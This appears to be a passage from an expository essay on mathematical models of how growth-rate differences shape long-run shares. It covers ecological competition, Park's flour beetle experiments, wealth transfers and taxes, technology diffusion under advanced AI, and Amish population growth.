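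This reversal would be hard to foresee from the first 50 years of data. The faster actor has a 91 percent share at year 50, and would have had 92 percent without a ceiling.

### A shared ceiling that slows everyone in proportion

The actors may instead draw on the same limited supply, so that each one's growth slows as their total size, N, approaches a shared ceiling, K. In the simplest version, crowding reduces every growth rate by the same percentage:

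dxᵢ/dt = rᵢxᵢ(1 − N/K).

Chotibut and Nelson (2016), in *Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes*, analyse this model for two competing species. The term in brackets is the same for both, so the ratio of their growth rates is always r₁/r₂, however crowded the habitat becomes. It follows that

x₁(t)/x₁(0) = (x₂(t)/x₂(0))^(r₁/r₂).

When the total reaches K, both growth rates are zero and the shares stop changing. Any mixture of the two species that adds up to K can last, and the starting point determines which mixture they reach.

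Final shares are more unequal when there is more room to grow before the freeze. Suppose two actors start equal and one's growth rate is 1.1 times the other's. If the slower actor grows 1,000-fold before the freeze, the faster one grows 1,000^1.1, or about 2,000-fold, and ends up with 67 percent of the total. If the slower actor grows a million-fold, the faster one grows about four million-fold and ends up with 80 percent.

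Doubling both growth rates would make the shares freeze sooner but leave their final values unchanged. With a ceiling, the final shares depend on the ratio of the growth rates, not on the difference between them as under unlimited growth.

### A shared ceiling with turnover

A total can also stop growing because losses catch up with growth. If every actor loses the same fraction of its size per year, φ(t), then

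dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − φ(t)).

The loss rate φ may rise as the total approaches its ceiling, but at any moment it is the same for everyone. The log odds therefore rise at the rate (g₁ − φ) − (g₂ − φ) = g₁ − g₂, so shares change exactly as they would without a ceiling. Hardin's bank is an example of turnover because each seizure takes the same proportion of both accounts.

When the total is fixed, a slower actor whose share vanishes also shrinks toward zero, whereas under unlimited growth it could keep growing as its share vanished. If the faster actor grows at 10 percent before losses and holds nearly everything, the loss rate φ must be close to 10 percent, so a rival that grows at 5 percent before losses shrinks by about 5 percent a year.

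The table shows the faster actor's share when growth rates are 10 and 5 percent and both actors start at size 1. The separate ceilings are 1,000 each, and the shared ceiling is 2,000.

| Year | Separate ceilings | Shared ceiling, growth slows in proportion | Shared ceiling, turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| 70 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.3% |
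| 200 | 51% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Long run | 50% | 98% | 100% |

### Whether the gap survives at the ceiling

To predict what a shared ceiling does, one has to ask whether it shrinks the gap between the growth rates or subtracts the same amount from both. A model that the mathematician Vito Volterra published in 1928 covers both possibilities. As Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, present it, each species grows according to

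dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(εᵢ − γᵢF),

where εᵢ is its growth rate without crowding, F measures crowding and rises with the size of every species, and γᵢ is the species' sensitivity to crowding. If all species are equally sensitive, crowding subtracts the same amount from every rate, as turnover does, and the fastest grower takes over. If sensitivity is proportional to ε, crowding reduces all rates by the same percentage and shares freeze.

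In every other case, the species with the highest ratio ε/γ wins. This ratio is the level of crowding at which a species stops growing, so the winner is the species that tolerates the most crowding, which is not necessarily the one that grows fastest.

For example, let one species have an uncrowded growth rate of 10 percent a year and stop growing when F reaches 1, while another has a rate of 5 percent and stops at 1.25. The first species fills most of the habitat while there is room. Once F reaches 1, it stops growing, but the second species still grows by 1 percent a year. As the second species spreads, F rises towards 1.25, and at that level the first species shrinks by 2.5 percent a year. The first species eventually disappears, even though it grows twice as fast in an empty habitat.

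Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, found a trade-off of this kind between two single-celled organisms. *Paramecium caudatum* multiplied faster, but *Paramecium aurelia* was more resistant to the waste products that build up in a crowded culture. They concluded that *P. caudatum* has the advantage if competition depends on using up food quickly.

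Continuing deaths don't guarantee that the faster type takes over. Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, model two types that live on one resource. Scarcity reduces births, while each type dies at its own constant rate. They prove that the type with more births per death takes over, provided there is enough of the resource to support it. If the two types have the same number of births per death, their shares stop changing, even if one breeds and dies twice as fast as the other. Births and deaths continue, but the faster breeder also has a higher death rate, so the losses don't cancel as they do in Hardin's bank.

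Martin and Steinsaltz argue that an exact tie arises naturally, because birth and death rates both tend to fall as body mass rises, roughly in inverse proportion to its fourth root. With a near tie, shares would also appear frozen for a very long time. Suppose two types both grow at 5 percent a year when uncrowded, but one stops growing at a total 1 percent higher than the other does. At the ceiling, their growth rates differ by only about 0.05 percentage points, and the type with the higher limit takes about 9,200 years to go from half the total to 99 percent.

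### Die-offs and chance

Frozen shares start to change again if something clears space. Suppose a disaster kills 90 percent of each of two types in a habitat where crowding slows their growth by the same proportion. The disaster leaves their shares unchanged, but the faster type gains share during the recovery. If it grows at 1.1 times its rival's rate, one recovery raises its share from 50 to 55 percent, and 22 recoveries raise it past 99 percent. Each recovery adds about the same amount to the log odds, so the log odds grow without limit if the disasters never stop.

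A gradual decline has the opposite effect. If the ceiling falls and both types shrink towards it under the same equation, the faster type shrinks more quickly and loses share. It regains exactly what it lost if the ceiling later returns to its old level. In this model, a type with a high growth rate is more sensitive to conditions, so it gains share when the populations grow and loses share when they shrink.

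Chance slightly favours the slower species. Chotibut and Nelson showed that when populations are finite, random births and deaths make shares wander along the line of possible mixtures until one species is gone. The faster species has more births and deaths in any period, so its numbers fluctuate more, which lowers its expected share. This effect is inversely proportional to population size, so it is very weak in large populations.

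Martin and Steinsaltz combine the two effects to address an old puzzle in biology: why organisms haven't all evolved to breed as fast as possible, if small advantages in growth rate lead to overwhelming dominance, or to live as long as possible, if long life is an advantage in crowded habitats. In their model, everyday chance favours slower lives, while mass deaths favour faster ones. For some kinds of catastrophe, evolution tends towards an intermediate speed, which is higher when catastrophes are more frequent or more severe. The result applies to types with equal births per death. In a large population, a clear advantage in births per death would normally outweigh both effects.

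### Competitors that limit themselves more than each other

Two islands and one shared habitat are extreme cases. Most competitors overlap only partly, because they eat somewhat different foods or serve somewhat different customers. The competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, named after Volterra and the mathematician Alfred Lotka, describe the range in between:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁(1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/K₁)

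dx₂/dt = r₂x₂(1 − (x₂ + a₂₁x₁)/K₂).

The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one more unit of type 2 crowds type 1, compared with one more unit of type 1. If both coefficients are 0, the types have separate ceilings. If both are 1 and the ceilings are equal, the equations become the model in which shares freeze.

Two types can coexist if each can grow when it is rare and the other is at its ceiling. When type 1 is rare, its growth rate is r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁), which is positive if a₁₂/K₁ is less than 1/K₂. Here a₁₂/K₁ is how strongly a unit of type 2 limits type 1, and 1/K₂ is how strongly it limits type 2. The condition for type 2 is the same with the types swapped, so the two coexist when each limits itself more than it limits the other.

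Growth rates don't appear in this condition or in the final shares. With equal ceilings, type 1 ends up with (1 − a₁₂)/(2 − a₁₂ − a₂₁) of the total. If a₁₂ is 0.5 and a₂₁ is 0.8, type 1's share is 71 percent, whichever type grows faster. Firms that make their products slightly different, one of Hardin's examples, are trying to lower these coefficients.

The equations allow three other outcomes. In two of them, one for each possible winner, only one type can grow when rare, and it wins from any starting point. In the third, neither can grow when rare, because each limits the other more than itself, so whichever gets far enough ahead excludes the other. Ecologists call this a priority effect. Growth rates matter again in this case, because if two types are otherwise identical and start equally small, the faster grower becomes abundant first and excludes the other. But a slower grower with a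 large enough head start can exclude a faster one.

### Coexistence through fluctuations

In Volterra's model, two species that depend on a single resource can't coexist unless they are exactly tied. For decades, ecologists tried to generalize this into a rule that the number of species can't exceed the number of resources. Armstrong and McGehee use a simulation of two predators that eat the same prey to explain why the rule fails when populations fluctuate.

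The first predator can eat only so fast, so its growth levels off when prey are plentiful, while the second predator's growth keeps rising with the amount of prey. At a constant prey density, the first needs a density of 100 to keep its numbers steady and the second needs 110. If densities stayed constant, the first predator would win because it would hold the prey at 100, which is too low to sustain the second.

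However, when the first predator lives alone with the prey, their numbers rise and fall in a regular cycle instead of settling down. The predator gains little from the peaks in prey, since it can't eat much faster than usual, so to survive the troughs it needs a higher average prey density than it would in steady conditions. That average is above 110, so the second predator can spread. When the second predator is common, it damps the cycle and holds the prey near 110, a density at which the first predator grows. Each predator thus creates conditions that favour the other, and the gap between their growth rates keeps changing sign instead of adding up.

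Later work by other mathematicians extended the result to any number of species on one prey. Armstrong and McGehee also proved that, at fixed densities, the number of coexisting species can never exceed the number of resources. With a single resource that is simply occupied and released, such as space, fluctuations don't let more species coexist either, because the system always settles to fixed densities. The species that can survive on the least of the resource then displaces the others.

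The competitors produce these cycles themselves, unlike the random good and bad years that raise or lower long-run log growth. The cycles also depend on details of the predators' appetites, so the example proves that coexistence is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Armstrong and McGehee also accepted the objection that chance eventually wipes out any finite population, so they treated coexistence in such equations as a strong tendency, not a guarantee that it lasts forever.

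### Park's flour beetles

Thomas Park's beetle experiments, which puzzled Hardin because the winning species varied, ran from the 1940s to the 1960s. Park put two species, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, together in vials of flour and yeast, which they ate and lived in. Every 30 days, for up to five years, he sifted out the beetles, counted them and returned them to fresh flour. His 1954 experiment used six combinations of temperature and humidity and equal starting numbers of each species. *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology* (Griesemer 1988) gives the results, along with each species' average density when living alone.

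| Climate | *T. castaneum*, density alone | *T. confusum*, density alone | Contests *T. castaneum* won | Contests *T. confusum* won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, wet | 38 | 41 | 100% | 0% |
| Hot, dry | 10 | 24 | 10% | 90% |
| Temperate, wet | 50 | 33 | 86% | 14% |
| Temperate, dry | 19 | 30 | 13% | 87% |
| Cold, wet | 45 | 28 | 29% | 71% |
| Cold, dry | 3 | 26 | 0% | 100% |

One species eliminated the other in every vial, but in four of the six climates the winner varied between vials that Park had set up in the same way. How well a species did alone didn't reliably predict the winner either. In the cold, wet climate, *T. castaneum* reached the higher density when each species was grown alone, but it lost most of the contests. The cold, dry result is weak evidence about competition, because *T. castaneum* couldn't sustain itself there even without a rival.

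Griesemer describes two explanations for why the winner varied. One is luck in births and deaths. The other, from the geneticist Michael Lerner, is that the few founding beetles in each vial happened to carry better or worse genes. Experiments in 1976 favoured luck, since the outcome varied even when the founding populations were large. According to *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, populations that had won earlier contests were also no more likely to win again, as one would expect if they had won by luck.

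Johnson, Dallas and Hastings (2024), in *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities*, found that starting numbers matter more than either explanation suggests. They put between 0 and 256 adults of each species in each of more than 750 containers, removed them after a day of egg-laying, and counted the new adults five weeks after the start. From these counts they estimated how fast each species lays eggs and how fast it eats its own eggs and the other's.

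*T. castaneum* females laid about 9.4 eggs a day, compared with 5.6 for *T. confusum*. However, females of each species were estimated to eat about 1.5 times as many of the other's eggs as of their own, relative to the number each species laid. Each species thus limited its rival more than itself, which is the condition for a priority effect. In simulations over many generations, the starting numbers alone predicted the winner 94 percent of the time. Chance determined the winner mainly when those numbers were close to the dividing line between the two outcomes.

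Arrival time has a similar effect. *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations per season* describes a more recent experiment with the same beetles. Species that arrived earlier generally ended up with larger populations, and *T. castaneum* could exclude *T. confusum* completely if it arrived first.

Luck also speeds up exclusion. When Johnson and colleagues started their simulations with four adults of each species, both species were still present after ten generations in only a quarter of the runs, compared with three quarters when there was no random variation in egg-laying. Real competition could take much longer. Desharnais, Edmunds and colleagues report in *Species competition* that Park kept one set of mixed cultures going until a species died out, and the longest lasted 1,740 days.

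Park worried that the impossibility of coexistence "runs the risk of becoming dogma", and his last experiment produced a possible exception. *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003) reports that one species died out in 24 of 25 mixed cultures, but both survived for all 960 days in the other, which had started with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*. Edmunds and colleagues showed that a model with separate life stages can have a stable cycle in which both species persist, alongside two outcomes in which one excludes the other. They chose biologically plausible values for the model but did not fit it to Park's counts, which they considered inadequate for that.

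Johnson and colleagues think the culture was probably just slow to reach exclusion. In their simulations, more than 5 percent of contests lasted over 20 generations, or about 700 days. Park also left the adults in the flour, where they ate most of the eggs, so few new generations could grow up in 960 days. Mixed populations last longest when they happen to stay near the balance point between the two species, where the pull towards either outcome is weakest, so an unstable balance can look stable. A single culture isn't enough evidence to decide, and a fire destroyed the original data from Park's long-term experiments.

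## Transfers between fast and slow actors

Park's beetles could not change species, but money, people and knowledge do move between competitors through taxes, gifts, religious conversion and imitation. If the faster actor regularly passes even a small fixed fraction of its stock to the slower one, the slower actor's share no longer tends to zero.

### A fixed fraction of the faster actor's stock

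Let the transfer rate, τ, be the fraction of the faster actor's stock that passes to the slower actor each year, and suppose the slower actor reinvests all of it. The two sizes then change according to

dX₁/dt = (g₁ − τ)X₁

dX₂/dt = g₂X₂ + τX₁.

The transfer moves stock without creating or destroying any, so it adds only one term to the logistic equation for the faster actor's share, s:

ds/dt = Δs(1 − s) − τs = s(Δ(1 − s) − τ).

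Here Δ is the rate gap before the transfer. The share stops changing when Δ(1 − s) equals τ, which means that the slower actor's share, 1 − s, settles at

τ/Δ.

With a gap of 2 points and a transfer of 0.2 percent a year, the slower actor ends up with 10 percent of the total from any starting point, because it gains share whenever it has less than that and loses share whenever it has more. If τ is at least as large as Δ, the transfer outweighs the growth advantage at every share, and the slower actor's share tends to one.

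In the long run, both actors grow at g₁ − τ. If they would grow at 5 and 3 percent on their own, a transfer of 0.2 percent brings both to 4.8 percent. The faster actor loses 0.2 percentage points of growth, and the slower actor gains 1.8.

Geneticists know this result as mutation–selection balance. A harmful version of a gene spreads more slowly than the normal version but never disappears, because copying errors keep turning normal genes into harmful ones. Suppose that, in an organism with one copy of each gene, errors convert one normal gene in 100,000 each generation and the harmful version has a 1 percent disadvantage. Its frequency settles at 0.00001/0.01, or 0.1 percent. In 1935 Haldane used this kind of balance to estimate how often the gene for haemophilia arose by mutation, based on how common the disease was among men and how few children those men had.

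Many organisms, including humans, carry two copies of most genes, and some harmful versions do damage only when both copies are harmful. As such a version becomes rarer, a larger fraction of its copies are in healthy carriers, so its average disadvantage shrinks. Its frequency settles at the square root of the earlier ratio, about 3.2 percent in this example. A small transfer therefore preserves a much larger share when the growth gap narrows as the slower type gets rarer.

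### Many actors

With more than two actors, the transfers form a network, and the growth and transfer rates fit into a square table, or matrix. Each diagonal entry is an actor's own growth rate minus the total rate at which it passes stock to others. The other entries are the rates at which stock passes from one actor to another. The network is connected if stock can travel from any actor to any other, directly or through intermediaries. In a connected network, every actor holds some stock from each of the others after a year, so the matrix that converts this year's sizes into next year's contains only positive numbers.

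Oskar Perron proved in 1907 that every such matrix has a unique eigenvalue of largest magnitude, with an eigenvector whose entries are all positive. Georg Frobenius extended the theorem in 1912. An eigenvector is a mixture of sizes that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue, so its proportions stay the same. Other mixtures grow more slowly or cancel out, so the shares converge to the proportions of the positive eigenvector from any starting point. Any connected pattern of proportional transfers at fixed rates therefore leaves every actor a positive share.

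A slow actor's long-run share can be tiny even when it receives transfers. Suppose one actor grows at 5 percent a year and three others at 3 percent, and each passes 0.1 percent of its stock to the next in a ring each year. The actor that receives directly from the fastest one ends up with 4.8 percent of the total, the next with 0.24 percent and the last with 0.012 percent. Each further step around the ring divides the share by 20, the ratio of the growth gap to the transfer rate.

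The direction of the flow matters more than whether it goes both ways. With two actors, a one-way flow from the faster to the slower is enough to keep the slower one's share from vanishing. If the slower actor also sends back 0.2 percent a year, its final share in the first example falls only from 10 to 9 percent. A flow only from the slower to the faster makes the slower one's share vanish sooner.

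### Payments that don't preserve a share

The result depends on the transfer growing in step with the faster actor and on the recipient reinvesting it. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions is missing. Both actors start at size 100, and one grows at 5 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent.

| Yearly transfer to the slower actor | Its share after 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
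|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| Fixed sum of 0.2, reinvested | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 percent of the faster actor's stock, consumed | 14.2% | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 percent of the faster actor's stock, reinvested | 20.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

In the first year, the fixed sum equals 0.2 percent of the faster actor's stock. After a century, that stock is more than 140 times as large, so the same payment is a negligible fraction of it. Even if paid forever, the fixed sum raises the slower actor's size relative to the faster one's by only 11 percent. A rising payment also fails to keep the recipient's share from tending to zero unless it grows at least as fast as the faster actor's stock. For example, a payment that rises by 4 percent a year is not enough if the stock grows by 5 percent.

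A recipient that consumes the payments keeps a lasting share of consumption while its share of ownership vanishes. Suppose the faster actor consumes 1 percent of its stock each year and pays another 0.2 percent to the slower actor, which consumes it. In the long run, the slower actor receives one sixth of all consumption, while its share of the stock tends to zero. Whether it has lost out depends on what the stock is used for. If ownership also brings political or military power, one sixth of consumption doesn't replace that power, and the slower actor depends on the owner's willingness to keep paying.

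### Taxes on consumption and capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue divided equally among everyone, "still leads to complete capital concentration" in the limit. They assume that output is proportional to capital, as it might be under full automation. The result is puzzling at first because each payment grows with the economy, which seems to meet the condition for preserving a share.

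The tax takes the same percentage of consumption every year, so it doesn't change the reward for waiting. Economists like it because it discourages neither work nor saving in such an economy. But patient households still save more than impatient ones. The equal payments act like wages in Ramsey's economy, so impatient households run down their capital and then live on the payments. If every household reinvested a fixed part of each payment, all of them would keep some capital, but impatient households have no reason to do so.

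Suppose one household in a hundred eventually owns all the capital, and a consumption tax adds 50 percent to prices. The government then collects a third of all consumer spending and pays it out equally to all households, so the 99 percent of households without capital have about a third of all consumption.

That may be acceptable to anyone who cares only about living standards. Trammell and Patel argue that anyone who dislikes concentrated wealth for other reasons, such as its political effects, needs a different tax, one where the present value of a person's future tax bill is a larger share of their wealth the richer they are. Their main proposal is a steeply progressive tax on capital.

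A progressive wealth tax changes the gap between fortunes' growth rates. A flat wealth tax lowers every growth rate by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged, so any equalising effect comes from how the government distributes the revenue. For example, a progressive tax rate might rise by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in wealth. If one family's fortune would otherwise grow one point faster than another's, its higher tax rate cancels that advantage once it is ten times as large. Its share of the two fortunes then settles at 91 percent, whatever the government does with the revenue.

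Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would discourage saving, which permanently slows growth in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. They think taxes on large inheritances would do less harm, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future consumption, and about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. They also suggest extending the minimum spending rule that already applies to foundations to individuals, which would narrow the gap by making the thriftiest owners save less.

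Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but at a 100 percent return it takes less than a year. A tax on land and other natural resources avoids this problem because nobody can move them, but it can't collect more than they earn, which is only about 5 percent of the world's income. Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective capital tax would need international coordination. They expect this to become harder, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital could outgrow the countries trying to sanction it.

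### Wealth reallocation in the United States

Real economies contain many transfers, some towards the poor and some towards the rich. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, estimated their net effect on American wealth from 1917 to 2012. In their model, everyone's wealth has the same average growth and volatility, and each person pays a fraction τ of their wealth each year and receives an equal share of the proceeds. When τ is zero, wealth concentrates by chance, as in Fernholz and Fernholz's model. When τ is positive, the distribution settles down. When τ is negative, money flows on balance from people with below-average wealth to those with above-average wealth, some of the poor fall ever deeper into debt, and the distribution never settles.

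They set average growth at 2.1 percent a year, in line with the growth of private wealth per person, and took volatility from the Dow Jones index of American shares. Then they simulated a million people and searched, year by year, for the τ that best reproduced the recorded wealth share of the richest 10 percent. They repeated this for smaller groups, down to the richest 0.01 percent.

Averaged over ten-year windows, the rate was negative during the stock-market boom of the 1920s and positive during the New Deal, the American social programmes of the 1930s. It peaked at about 2 percent a year and has been negative since the mid-1980s. The negative values came "as a shock" to Berman and colleagues, who had expected taxes and welfare spending to make the rate positive. They found much the same result with other measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient.

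The model gives everyone the same average growth rate, so if rich people in fact save more or earn higher returns, the estimated τ will be lower than the actual transfers. The estimate is better read as the balance between all transfers and all such advantages. A negative τ therefore doesn't prove that the government was taking from the poor. Transfers to poorer Americans may have continued after the mid-1980s but no longer offset the faster growth of large fortunes.

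The estimates also show that transfers work slowly. Even at the peak rate of 2 percent, the distribution would have needed about 50 years to approach its final state, and the rate did not stay that high for that long. The published version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis* (2021), concludes that inequality changes because the distribution is unstable over the periods that matter, even without outside shocks. Formulas such as τ/Δ give the share towards which a system is moving, which may be far from its present share. A researcher who assumed that American wealth had already settled would always infer a positive τ, because wealth can't settle when τ is negative.

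### Owning part of the faster asset

A slower actor can also keep a lasting share of the total without receiving any transfer, by investing in whatever grows faster. Suppose two actors each start with 100, and the slower one puts 10 of its 100 into the faster actor's asset, reinvests all the returns and never sells. Its other 90 eventually becomes a negligible part of the total, but the 10 grows exactly as fast as the other actor's 100. The slower actor's share settles at 10/110, or about 9 percent. If it got the stake by swapping assets with the faster actor instead, the initial amount in the faster asset would stay at 100, and its share would settle at 10 percent.

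The gap in growth rates affects only how long this takes. With rates of 5 and 3 percent, the slower actor's wealth at first grows at 3.2 percent a year. After 110 years, the stake makes up half of that wealth, and the growth rate has reached 4 percent and continues to rise towards 5 percent.

An investor who keeps the faster asset at a constant 10 percent of their wealth does much worse. They must sell some of it every year to buy more of the slower one, so their growth rate stays at 3.2 percent. The gap between their growth rate and the faster actor's narrows from 2 points to 1.8, and the faster actor goes from half the total to 99 percent in 255 years instead of 230. Rebalancing can raise long-run growth when assets fluctuate and none has a lasting advantage, but here one asset consistently grows faster.

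A stake in the faster asset protects the slower actor only while it grows as fast as the rest of that asset. If the slower actor spends 1 percent of its stake each year while the faster actor reinvests everything, the stake halves every 69 years relative to the faster actor's holdings. Dilution has the same effect, as when a company keeps issuing cheap shares to insiders. An owner can also lose the whole stake at once to confiscation or fraud.

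Many people own few of the assets that would grow fastest. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public shares held by households, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. About half the wealth of the poorest half is property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. To give small investors access to better investments, they suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

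### Copying technology

Knowledge differs from money because the leader still has it after someone else copies it. A laggard can therefore catch up without the leader shrinking. The further behind it is, the more it has left to copy. A simple way to describe this is to add β times the log ratio, ln R, to the laggard's growth rate, where R is the leader's size divided by the laggard's. The log ratio then changes according to

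d(ln R)/dt = Δ − β·ln R,

where Δ is the rate gap without copying. It settles at Δ/β.

With a gap of 2 points and β at 2 percent a year, the log ratio settles at 1, so the leader is 2.7 times as large as the laggard and the laggard has 27 percent of the total. If β is only 1 percent, the leader ends up 7.4 times as large. In either case the laggard eventually grows at the leader's rate, which fits Easterly and colleagues' suggestion that worldwide technology sets every country's long-run growth.

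In the equation, the benefit of copying keeps growing as the laggard falls further behind. In practice, a country may lack the schools, firms or infrastructure to absorb new methods beyond a certain pace. If copying can add at most 1.5 percentage points to the laggard's growth rate, and the leader would otherwise grow 2 points faster, the leader still grows at least half a point faster and the laggard's share tends to zero.

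Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end catch-up growth. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that made better use of their workers. If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A country rich in the right natural resources might still catch up somewhat, but foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

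Tom Davidson reaches a more hopeful conclusion for laggards in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, which researches advanced AI. He starts from a model in which AI can do both mental and physical work, so an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Its growth rate then rises in proportion to its size, and a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one even if both are equally efficient. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of total output and initially grow at 3 and 2 percent a year. The larger one has 86 percent after 30 years and 98 percent after 33. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

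Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. When countries trade extensively, their growth depends on their combined output, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead, even if it doesn't include the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to do that. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share by leading in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

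No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left the world market would lose output. Advanced computer chips, for instance, pass through specialised steps in many countries. But if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, each side's share of the total would stay the same and the larger side would still pull ahead. Davidson thinks a leader might accept such a loss, especially if its economy could recover within months or even weeks, or might separate gradually to avoid an outright fall in output.

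Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection. He expects competing AI companies to sell their services worldwide, because most of the factories, workers and raw materials that AI could make more productive are outside the leading country. AI systems built in the United States might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation there. To prevent this diffusion, the leading country's government would have to ban many profitable sales and stop spies, hackers and rivals who reverse-engineer products. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model partly by copying training methods from American firms.

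Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

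Davidson's conclusion is about a different source of growth from Trammell and Patel's. If machines replace workers, a poor country loses the advantage of cheap labour, as Trammell and Patel argue, but its firms can still copy designs for better machines. How much this helps depends on whether the country can afford the machines and whether the owners of the designs can keep them secret. Davidson says he doesn't know how strong diffusion would be, and past catch-up growth may not settle the question, because it combined copied technology with cheap labour.

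Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company could coordinate better than a country, so it could more easily prevent copying, but it would start from a much smaller base. If it acquired $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, that capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely, though he later came to see such fast doubling as more plausible.

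### Religious groups with large families

Transfers can also run from a fast-growing group to a slow-growing one, as when members leave a strict religious group for the wider society. In his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that strict religious groups would grow as a share of the population because they have many children and keep most of them as members. He calls these groups "endogenous growth sects", and Beliefnet quotes him as saying that they live apart from the rest of society and marry among themselves.

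The Amish, a Christian group known for farming and for avoiding much modern technology, are one of the clearest cases. According to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), their number in North America rose from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,000 in 2026, or 3.1 percent a year. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 percent of people born Amish stay in the church. He and his colleagues found only 154 outsiders who had joined over the past 70 or 80 years.

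If 15 percent of each Amish generation leave and generations are about 30 years apart, the transfer rate is roughly 0.54 percent a year. Without departures, the Amish would therefore grow at about 3.6 or 3.7 percent a year. If these rates lasted and the surrounding population had no other source of growth, everyone else's long-run share would be τ/Δ, or about 15 percent, and most of them would be descendants of people who had left the Amish. The Amish now make up about 0.1 percent of the population of the United States and Canada, and at these rates they would reach half in about 225 years.

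That is an illustration, not a forecast, since few groups have kept such rates for two centuries while growing several hundredfold. Amish fertility has been unusually stable so far. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) found an average of just over six children per woman in both a national survey and the Amish's own directories, much the same as for women born in the 1950s. But it also found signs that some less strict Amish women limit how many children they have. The Amish population grew by only 2.5 percent in the latest year, compared with an average of 3.3 percent from 2000 to 2025, although figures for a single year are rough. A shortage of affordable farmland could also limit growth. The Amish keep founding new settlements, 43 in the past year, partly to find such land.

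Departures also change the composition of the group that remains. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 percent of their children, the Old Order 86 percent and the more liberal New Order 60 percent. With equal birth rates, the Andy Weaver Amish would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than the New Order. Birth rates probably widen the difference, since Stone and colleagues found the highest marital fertility among families who farm and have no telephone. A group that loses its less committed members may thus become stricter and lose a smaller share of its people over time.

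Most of the groups in Kaufmann's book have not followed this path. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* (Juniewicz 2022) found that fertility had fallen substantially among Catholics, Mormons and Muslims. The main exceptions were traditional Anabaptists, such as the Amish, and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews. Mormon membership had grown by an average of more than 40 percent per decade since 1830, but grew by less than 20 percent in the 2010s.

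As family sizes fall, a group can stop growing even if only a modest share of its children leave. If women have 1.2 daughters on average and the group keeps 80 percent of its children, each generation is 96 percent as large as the one before, even though fertility is above replacement. Amish women have about three daughters, so their group would keep growing even if half of its children left.

Larger families might also become more common without any closed religious group. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, started from evidence that genes account for part of the variation in how many children people have. If one mother has one child and another has three, the mothers average two children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children, because three of the four grow up in the larger family. If children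 partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children, the next generation's average rises.

Collins and Page described family sizes by a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, in which the average child's family has exactly one more child than the average woman has. They assumed that 30 percent of this difference passes on through genes. The rest disappears because children also resemble the surrounding population. Average fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation. When they added this effect to the United Nations' forecasting model for countries where fertility had already fallen, projected world fertility at the end of the century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 rose from 11.3 to 12.4 billion.

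Partial inheritance slows the spread of large families in Collins and Page's model but doesn't stop it, because the Poisson assumption adds new variation every generation. Their forecast leaves out further cultural change, though they acknowledge that cultural or environmental change could make fertility rise faster or more slowly. The declines Juniewicz describes show that culture can lower fertility much faster than inheritance raises it.

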